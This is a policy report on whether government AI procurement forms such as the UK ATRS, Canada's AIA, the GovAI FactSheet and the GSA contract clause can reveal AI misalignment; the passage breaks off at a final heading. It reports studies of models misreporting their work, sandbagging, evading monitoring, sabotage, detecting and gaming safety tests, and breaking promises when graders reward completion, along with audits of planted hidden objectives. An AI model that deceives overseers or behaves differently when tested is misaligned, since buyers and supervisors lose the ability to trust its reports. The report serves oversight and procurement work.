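# Do government AI procurement questionnaires reveal misalignment risk?

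## Misalignment risk and the forms public buyers use

AI procurement questionnaires are the standard forms and documentation requests that governments use when they buy AI systems or put them into service. They include the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the FactSheet that US state and local governments use to question vendors, and the documentation that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to obtain. Officials use them to find out what a system does, what data went into it and whom it might harm. A newer question is whether the answers would also reveal misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers or users did not intend.

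The question arises because the AI that governments buy has changed. The older forms were developed for software that scores an application or flags a record and leaves a civil servant to decide. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* still defines algorithmic transparency as "being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions". Governments now also buy general-purpose language models, as well as agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, said that roughly 3.5 million federal employees had access to AI tools through its agreements. GSA's *Buy SI* page offers Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the agency's current label for AI). *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD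 Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) described a move from tools that support decisions to systems that act. The working group's members, who come from several governments, think capabilities are advancing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

Official records of these general tools can be very thin. US agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies rated 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, and that 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. OMB created a separate inventory category for common commercial tools so that agencies could focus on the specialised and high-impact uses, as ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* explains.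 In the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the resulting record for drafting documents with AI consists of a "Y", the product name "M365 Copilot" and a band for the number of users, 1 to 100.

### Three kinds of misalignment risk

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. For example, a benefits office might train a model to settle claims and give it accurate feedback, with credit only for claims it settles correctly. Nearly all the training files are simple, so the quick settlement is nearly always the right one. A model that learned to close cases quickly would therefore earn almost the same credit as one that learned to settle them correctly. If the eligibility rules then change and complicated claims arrive, the model that learned to close cases quickly keeps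 doing so, and writes fluent refusal letters that cite the proper regulation.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, traced this fault to the way training selects a model. Training searches for settings of a network's parameters that score well on the training data. Two settings can both score well there and still behave differently on new data, and which one training finds depends partly on chance. One of their experiments resembles the benefits office example. An agent earned reward by chopping trees in a small simulated world where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, every improvement in its chopping raised its reward, so its experience gave it no way to distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world, then earned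 almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

The feedback in that experiment was correct. If the benefits office had instead rewarded the model simply for closing cases, the fault would lie in the instructions. Researchers call that specification gaming, and an official could in principle spot it by reading what the system is rewarded for. With goal misgeneralization, the stated objective is correct, so an official can't detect the problem by reading it.

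The fault also occurs in language models that nobody has retrained. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. A contractor that writes prompts for a government department could therefore introduce the same fault without changing the underlying model.

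An oversight gap is a point at which no person or monitor could notice, stop or reverse what the system does. The gap is a feature of the office using the system, so it can exist even around a well-behaved model, but it matters for misalignment risk because it determines how long a misaligned system runs before anyone acts. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department's IT program manager and security lead, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. Rojas wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", but he would give them minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. Those controls should catch an agent that reaches into a system it isn't authorized to use, but probably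 not one that makes bad judgements inside a system where it is allowed to work.

Deception risk is the chance that a model misleads its users, testers or monitors about what it is doing or why. Suppose a tax authority has an agent reconcile supplier payments overnight and write a report each morning. The agent fails to open a third of the invoices but reports that it checked them all. An office that supervises by reading reports, as Rojas proposes in part, has no other evidence of what the agent did. The evidence that models can behave like this comes largely from staged tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policy readers from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists documented cases of models lying, hiding capabilities, sabotaging tasks and, in simulations, blackmailing people. The guide stresses that many of the worst examples arose because researchers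 deliberately introduced conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to escape oversight. The tests therefore show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in a government office.

Testing a model before purchase reveals less about misalignment when the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 countries back, found that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, according to the summary by Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. GSA advises agencies to try AI tools in sandboxes and small pilots before they buy at scale. This is a sensible way to find out whether a tool works, but a model that behaves differently when it detects a trial could still pass.

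### Bias, error, privacy loss and misuse

The people who shaped the forms were worried about risks other than misalignment. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 11 US state and federal officials in early 2022 and later workshops with 25 more, who discussed a draft. Its chapter on risk covers vague definitions of AI, bias, uncertainty in predictions, and transparency and accountability. Most of the officials interviewed thought AI was only slightly riskier than other technology. The chapter does not cover systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, and procurement offices had little reason to consider that risk in 2022.

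Checks for those older problems can miss misalignment, as the benefits model shows. If the model were biased, it would wrongly refuse one group's claims more often than another's, and comparing outcomes by group would reveal this. Ordinary errors, such as misread dates and wrong sums, would lower its accuracy score. Privacy loss would mean that claimants' records end up where they should not, and misuse would mean that a person uses the tool for a forbidden purpose. A model that has learned to close cases quickly could still treat every group alike, score well on last year's files, leak nothing and take orders only from authorised staff.

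These categories overlap in practice. A model that rushes complicated claims may well produce a skewed outcome that a bias check picks up, because such claims tend to come from people with complicated lives. Misalignment is even harder to distinguish from error. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often makes a system fail at its task too, and that an outside observer sees only behaviour. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model is misaligned if it could do the intended task with little extra tuning and its behaviour fits some other goal better. A procurement officer can apply this definition without looking inside the model or taking a view on what it "wants".

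There is still a reason to separate incompetence from misalignment, which is that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm. Shah and colleagues also tested another team's agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, an incompetent failure that did little harm. When they swapped the guide for one that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, collected penalties and did worse than if it had done nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point more generally: an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report also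 puts reliability failures and loss of control under separate headings, though the report adds that agents make even ordinary failures worse because people have less time to step in.

### Who answers, and what follows from the answer

Public bodies complete the ATRS and the AIA about their own use of a system and publish the results, although people often call all these documents vendor questionnaires. Vendors must supply some of the answers, because a department cannot by itself describe how a model it bought was trained, but the department signs the form. By contrast, the vendor writes the FactSheet for the public buyer to read.

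| Instrument | Who answers | When | Who reads the answer | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI FactSheet | Vendor | Before award, often at first contact | Buying officials, and the public where the coalition posts it | A place in the coalition's registry; follow-up questions if the buyer has any |
| Documentation under the OMB memoranda | Vendor, at the agency's request | Mostly before award | The agency | The agency can write the answers into the contract |
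| AIA | Government department | Before deployment | The department and the public | The score sets which safeguards the department must apply |
| ATRS | Public body | Around deployment | The public | Publication |
| GSA's AI contract clause | Contractor | After award | The contracting officer | The government can test the model or suspend its use |
| System card | Developer | At the model's release | Anyone | Nothing under the buyer's contract |

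*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that the FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions and that the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, reviews completed sheets mainly for completeness, leaving each government to judge whether the answers are accurate. A vendor therefore faces little consequence for a vague answer.

GSA's clause, in force since 19 October 2026, is stricter. It covers chatbots and agentic systems by name and gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026). Contractors also have seven days to tell the government of any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its outputs less truthful, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run its own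 automated assessments of the model, including for truthfulness and safety, and may suspend it at any time. This duty to report may suit misalignment better than a questionnaire that a vendor fills in once, because a model can change after the award and some faults appear only in use. Its weakness is that the contractor must decide what counts as "material" before reporting anything.

### Who knows what along the supply chain

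A questionnaire answer is limited by what its writer knows, and in government AI that knowledge is spread across several organisations. A developer trains the underlying model. An integrator builds a product on top of it, with its own prompts, tools and sometimes further training. A reseller only passes on licences. Any of these may be the vendor, the company that sells to the public buyer. Agencies can buy OpenAI's ChatGPT directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, and GSA's catalogue also directs buyers of Claude, Gemini and Grok to a reseller. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes both agencies that sought out AI and cases where industry introduced it to them.

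The developer holds the training records, the alignment test results and any knowledge of the model's evaluation awareness, so it has most of the evidence on deception risk. The integrator knows the prompts, tools and permissions that an agent receives. The public buyer knows which staff check the output, how many cases each of them handles and whether they ever overrule the system, so it is usually best placed to identify an oversight gap. A reseller may know little beyond the price and licence terms. Goal misgeneralization is hard to detect because someone has to compare the conditions in which the system learned with those in which it now works, and typically no single organisation has seen both.

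Many of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study build on models from upstream developers, and often have no access to the training data or the model's internals, even when an agency asks. The researchers describe these vendors as unable rather than unwilling to provide the information. One suggestion from the interviews was to add a standard menu of common foundation models to the FactSheet, because "everyone is using GPT". Buyers would then at least know whose system card to read. They are poorly placed to find the missing information themselves. A former GSA employee told Autio and colleagues that nine times out of ten, government offices lack the data and tools to evaluate AI, and many contractors never deal directly with the agencies that use their products.

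*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), a note to clients, explains that GSA's June 2026 draft extended the clause's duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies with no part in the main contract. Industry objected. The chipmaker Nvidia wrote in its comment that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the final text largely matches that position. Duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the definitions of developer, integrator, operator and service provider have been removed. The main contractor must still use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and document the work. But a developer that licenses its model to a cloud host and never handles government data appears to owe the buyer nothing under the clause, even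 when it is the only company that has tested the model for deception.

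## What it takes for an answer to reveal misalignment

Even a developer that has tested its model for deception may have no reason to share the result, and if it does share it, the public buyer may have no way to check it. An answer on a form tells a buyer something about misalignment only if it meets four conditions:

1. The respondent knows the relevant fact.
2. The respondent has a reason to report it.
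3. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, can check the answer.
4. A system with the problem would probably produce a different answer from a system without it.

An answer usually fails to reveal misalignment if even one condition is missing. Suppose the benefits office asks its vendor how the model performs on complicated claims. A vendor that tested only ordinary files doesn't know. A vendor that ran the right test and got a bad result might lose the sale by reporting it. If the vendor writes "performs well across all claim types" and attaches no evidence, the office can't tell whether that's true. The vendor might instead attach an accurate, checkable score from last year's files, but a model that had learned only to close cases quickly would score almost as well as one that had learned to decide them correctly.

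A question is diagnostic if respondents would likely answer it differently for a misaligned system than for an aligned one. A box-ticking question gets the same acceptable answer from nearly every respondent, whatever the system is like.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much these two kinds of question differ. If 100 of the 1,000 AI systems offered to public buyers have a serious hidden problem, a buyer who knows nothing else about a system should put the chance of a problem at 10%.

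One form contains the question "Is there human oversight?" Respondents say yes for 98% of the problem systems and 99% of the others. Most of them are honest, since nearly every office has someone nominally responsible for the output. Another form contains a request for the results of named tests for hidden misbehaviour, with the full report attached. A response counts as clean only if the report arrives, covers those tests and contains no serious finding, so a vague summary or a missing report is not clean. Responses are clean for 30% of the problem systems and 80% of the others.

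| Reply | Systems with the problem (100) | Systems without it (900) | Chance of a problem after this reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes, there is human oversight" | 98 | 891 | 9.9% |
| "No" | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Clean test report | 30 | 720 | 4% |
| Any other return | 70 | 180 | 28% |

A yes leaves the buyer almost exactly where it started. A no is more informative, but only 11 respondents in 1,000 give it. The clean report lowers the chance from 10% to 4%:

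(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.04

How much an answer reveals depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates, which the buyer multiplies by the starting odds, 1 to 9, to get the new odds. A problem system is 0.99 times as likely as a sound one to get a yes, but only 0.375 times as likely to get a clean report. A longer form therefore needn't be better. If twenty questions like the one about oversight all got a yes, and the answers were independent, the chance of a problem would fall only from 10% to 8.3%. Even that overstates the form's usefulness, because one person probably writes all twenty answers from the same product brief.

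Thirty problem systems get through with a clean test report. Of the 250 systems with any other return, 180 have no serious problem, so a buyer who rejected them all would turn away 180 sound systems to avoid 70 faulty ones. Such a return is better treated as a reason to investigate.

### Why good vendors should disclose everything, and why they might not

Economic theory suggests that a buyer shouldn't need to press vendors hard. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it voluntarily. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning, which economists call unraveling. The seller with the best news discloses it, buyers then think less of everyone who stayed silent, so the seller with the next-best news discloses too.

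Suppose that five vendors sell similar systems and each knows the chance that its own has a hidden problem: 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18% (invented numbers again). A buyer who hears nothing assumes the average, 10%. The 2% vendor gains by proving its figure, so it does. The four silent vendors now average 12%, so the 6% vendor gains by disclosing too. That raises the average of the silent vendors to 14%, and the 10% vendor discloses. The last two average 16%, so the 14% vendor discloses, and the buyer can work out that the remaining vendor has the riskiest system.

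Several assumptions behind this result fail for AI procurement. It assumes that the vendor knows its own risk and that the buyer knows the vendor has this information. But many vendors know little about the models they build on, so a vendor may stay silent only because it doesn't know its risk. The result also assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie. If a form doesn't require evidence, the 18% vendor can give the same answer as the 2% vendor.

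Disclosure must also be free of expense and risk for the seller, but a serious audit takes skilled staff, and a full report might show attackers and competitors how the model fails. Sellers also need to know how buyers will react. If a developer tests thoroughly and reports forty failures, one agency may see it as candid and another as dangerous, while a rival that tested less has fewer failures to report. When a seller can't predict the reaction, staying silent may be safer.

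Lastly, the buyer has to treat silence as a sign of higher risk. If it keeps assuming 10% for any vendor that says nothing, the 2% and 6% vendors still gain by disclosing, but the 14% and 18% vendors do better by keeping quiet, and the unraveling stops halfway. The FactSheet process has this weakness, since a vendor loses little by giving a vague answer. A buyer can partly fix this by naming the report it wants and counting a missing one against the vendor, as in the worked example, but this doesn't help when the vendor itself lacks the information.

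### Goal misgeneralization in experiments

A developer's training scores may look perfect even when its model is misaligned, as experiments on goal misgeneralization have shown. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, designed so that agents learn skills that carry over to new ones. In one of the games, CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. No one could have determined from its training scores whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. Shah and colleagues' experiments with the tree-chopping agent and Gopher followed in 2022.

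*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains that this can happen when training was not varied enough, or when a proxy matched the intended goal throughout training but diverged from it later. In CoinRun the proxy was reaching the end of the level, and in the benefits office it is a quick settlement.

More varied training can reduce the fault, as the Procgen experiments found, but training also has to give enough weight to rare cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises the average score over all training situations. If complicated claims make up 1% of the benefits office's files, a model that mishandles every one of them loses only about 1% of its average score, so training that gets close to the best average can still produce such a model. The alternative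 minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the model's score in a situation and the best score possible there. Under that objective, one badly handled type of claim counts in full however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods resisted the fault better than ordinary random variation did, though they didn't always find the ideal solution. A vendor's description of how varied the training cases were is therefore more relevant to this risk than an overall accuracy figure.

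Most of these agents operated in small simulated worlds, and the experimenters knew which second goal to look for because they had designed the training so that it couldn't distinguish that goal from the intended one. The developer of a commercial model first has to guess what the second goal might be. The experiments show that good training scores can't rule out the fault, but they don't estimate how many products on the market have it.

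### Audits of models with planted objectives

A developer that doesn't know what a model has learned can investigate. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether such an investigation works. The researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Four teams that didn't know the objective then examined the model, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. So a developer can discover a concealed objective that it didn't know about, at least when skilled people look for one. A vendor that never ran such an audit could truthfully report that it knew of no hidden objective.

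Human teams are expensive and can play such a game only once, so later work has used AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent, which runs hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench is a larger and harder set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some would matter a good deal to a government, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Many of the models readily disclosed their planted behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to.

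An AI investigator then chatted with each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Among the models that researchers had trained most effectively to conceal themselves, average success was 22.2% in the hardest group. The method mattered even more for one group of models that turned sceptical of regulation when discussing specific AI legislation. Ordinary chat exposed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while two of the tools exposed it in 15. A vendor's statement that it audited a model and found nothing therefore means little unless the vendor also describes its method.

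On the overall figures, an auditor would miss between 42% and about 65% of problem systems, more than the 30% in the worked example. That comparison is rough. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better, but the researchers warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model.

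*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested whether auditors could distinguish sound models from ones that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three sound ones odd but harmless habits such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to sort them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It correctly identified one sandbagger, but it cleared the other and wrongly classified all three sound models as sandbaggers.

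The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct worked answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes also improved sound models, which made sandbaggers and sound models hard to tell apart. A public buyer that only rents access to a model usually can't train it this way. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Taylor and colleagues also note that a model deliberately trained to fool testers may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident.

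Audits do much better when the model does not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three versions of Claude trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign versions. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. Its individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but the software dropped that evidence when it averaged scores and summarized some 2,100 transcripts. A buyer who receives only such a summary could miss evidence of sabotage that the audit found.

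The saboteurs also behaved much more normally on most work unrelated to Anthropic, which suggests that an audit should use tasks like the buyer's own. A vendor's standard audit may not include anything like a benefits claim.

Results also depend on how the tester sets up the audit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a popular tool in which one model invents a scenario, the target model acts in it and other models score the behaviour from 1 to 10. They varied only the background material that the auditing model received. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real software project to draw on cut the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records of the target's past behaviour on a related test raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of the test, without the records,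 was enough to produce most of that increase. Neither material had a consistent effect on the other behaviours studied, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

This lets a vendor choose a flattering result. If the vendor in the worked example ran three independent versions of the test and sent only the best result, about 66% of problem systems and 99% of sound ones would produce a clean report. A clean report would then leave the chance of a problem at about 7% instead of 4%. A buyer can prevent this by specifying the set-up in advance or by asking for the results of every run.

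### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes a report of no misalignment weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noted in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that it has already influenced alignment test results. How much it matters to a buyer depends on what researchers measure: whether a model can recognise a test, whether it does so unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently.

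*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models would probably score higher.

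In a few months, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). The finding comes from Neo Research, which tested Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Counting how often a model mentions the test unprompted gives a lower bound. Apollo Research, a company that examines models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it seemed to be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 version, according to Forkast. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but write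 it down less.

Anthropic checks its models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, this activity linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer knows that the audit result needs adjusting but not which way to adjust it.

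Experiments that change what the model believes come closer to an answer, but their results are mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, on a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

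OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. A wrong description of the purpose moved the model's success rate in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may reconcile the two findings, because the line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. A test report can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be when the buyer uses it.

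Some models adjust their behavior to whatever they think earns a good score. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on documents that taught opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

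In normal training, where the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model like this behaves exactly like an honest one. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分* (钟, 2026) points out that the versions of o3 in the experiment had not yet had any safety training, so the percentages don't describe a finished product. But the experiment shows how a model that would lie under a different incentive could score well on an honesty test.

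In the worked example, 70 of the 100 problem systems failed to produce a clean report. If half of those 70 had recognised the test and behaved well, 65 problem systems would have produced clean reports instead of 30. A clean report would then leave an 8.3% chance of a problem, which is no better than twenty "yes" answers about human oversight.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing on realistic material. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. OpenAI reports that using such conversations seems to reduce evaluation awareness considerably. However, the method covers only risks that are already common enough to appear in current traffic. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see the evidence,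 because the conversations are private. A buyer may therefore have to choose between a test that outsiders can repeat and a more realistic one that it must take on trust.

Records of real use are another source of evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents for actual work. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and a similar share contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. A public buyer that keeps complete logs of its own agents could look for the same behaviour without relying on the vendor's answers, though only after the agents have started work.

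## What the UK and Canadian forms ask

In the UK's ATRS records, officials describe a tool in their own words, while on Canada's AIA they mostly choose from set answers that carry points. These documents would show that a system has the wrong goal, or that an agent falsely reported its own work, only if the tool needs a form and something on the form leads an official to write about the problem.

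### The UK record, field by field

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has nine sheets. One sheet, Tier 1, is a plain summary for the general public. The other eight make up Tier 2, which gives more detail for journalists, researchers, civil society groups and other public bodies. The government last updated the template in May 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that the update reworded the prompts and separated the data used to develop a model from the data a tool handles in operation. The service considers this fourth version better suited to off-the-shelf products and to pre-trained models such as large language models. More changes may follow, because the government is considering recommendations from an international review, according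 to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

*GOV.UK Chat*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, shows the layout of Tier 2. It is the record for a chatbot that answers questions using official guidance.

| Tier 2 sheet | Main fields |
| --- | --- |
| Owner and responsibility | Senior responsible owner; role of any third party; procurement procedure |
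| Description and rationale | Benefits; previous process; alternatives considered |
| Deployment context | Place in the wider process; human review; scale of use; training; appeals |
| Tool specification | System architecture; inputs and outputs; maintenance; models |
| Model specification | Version; task; architecture; performance; datasets |
| Development data | Quantity; sensitive attributes; representativeness; cleaning |
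| Operational data | Sources; sensitive attributes; processing; storage |
| Risks, mitigations and impact assessments | Impact assessments; risks and mitigations |

Data takes up more of the form than anything else. The chatbot's record has nine fields on development data and five on operational data, but only one each on human review, model performance and risks.

The human review field is the most obvious place to look for evidence of an oversight gap. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, an early version of the form, has an equivalent field that "describes the decisions that people take in the overall process", including any options for human review. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a UK government guide for public bodies, suggests about 150 words for the whole section on decision-making. It illustrates the section with a fictional council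 that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. Admissions staff check that the allocations make sense, schools review their own lists and a director approves the result before the council tells families. Staff can also override the algorithm.

That arrangement suits a decision that a council makes once a year. An agent that acts all day may leave no time for review. The form also has no separate field for how many people check the output or how long they spend on each case. The fictional council counts how many decisions its staff overrode and how many appeals succeeded, which would help a reader judge whether the review works. But these counts appear only in the example's entry on model performance, and the guide doesn't include them in its recommended measures.

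Public bodies choose which performance measures to report. The government suggests measures of accuracy, privacy and computational efficiency, and asks for a description of any checks for bias between groups. A department could add results for unusual cases, which would be relevant to goal misgeneralization. But it could also fill in the field with only an accuracy figure from last year's files, on which the benefits model would do well.

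The school example also makes a model's objectives look easier to state than they often are. The council's record lists the algorithm's objectives, which are to give children their preferred schools, keep total travel time low and place siblings together, so a parent who disagreed with them could object. A language model comes with no such list, and although the department can record the task it set, the model may have learned to do something else.

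The minimum entry for a model's architecture is the type of model, which for a large language model could be just "transformer". Departments often can't add much. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* record, for instance, notes that OpenAI has not released further details of GPT-5.2's architecture.

The risk field is open-ended. The government's guide suggests six categories: data, use of the tool, how well the model works, its outputs and decisions, the organisation, and public engagement. The risks in the school example are inaccurate travel times, unauthorised access and misuse of personal information. An official who worried that an agent might report work it hadn't done could enter that under outputs, but would have to think of it themselves.

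Once officials have the information they need, most take three to five hours to write a record. A central team then checks that they have filled in every applicable field and used language the public can understand. The guide states that this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". A record could therefore pass if it is clear and complete but wrong about how well staff supervise an agent.

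### Which tools need a record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for tools that either have "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interact directly with the general public. Influence counts as significant if the tool meaningfully helps with a decision, even if it only sorts or scores cases for someone else to decide. A decision has public effect if, for example, it has legal or economic consequences for people or affects whether they can get a benefit.

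A language model that summarises the public's responses to a consultation is in scope, even though officials read the summary and make the decision. So is a chatbot on a government website. Departments don't need a record for staff using Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise their own meetings, a chatbot that gives staff IT support, or a tool that writes internal emails and financial reports. The government's reason is that these last three uses involve no significant decision or direct contact with the public.

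The policy doesn't mention coding agents, but most would fall outside it for the same reason. Some cases are borderline because the government considers how a department uses a tool rather than the technology itself. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive but in scope when it reads paper applications for a public service, since it might misread some people's handwriting. By the same logic, a coding agent might need a record if it edits the code for calculating benefits, but not if it works on the staff intranet. The agent that reconciles a tax authority's supplier payments overnight is harder to classify. It never interacts with the public, but a payment it wrongly blocks would have an economic effect on someone.

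This test works reasonably well for software that helps to decide cases, but less well for agents, because the harm an agent can do also depends on its permissions. An internal agent that can delete files, change code or send messages could cause serious trouble without influencing a decision about any member of the public. It could also give a false account of its work, and the department might never have had to describe it in an ATRS record.

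Such an agent may not appear in any central count either. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that there is no single mandatory system for counting every AI tool in use across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

The requirement covers ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and the arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Other public bodies can publish records voluntarily. Tools need a record once they reach a pilot or full use, so a department can experiment with an agent before then without publishing anything.

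### What a record can leave out

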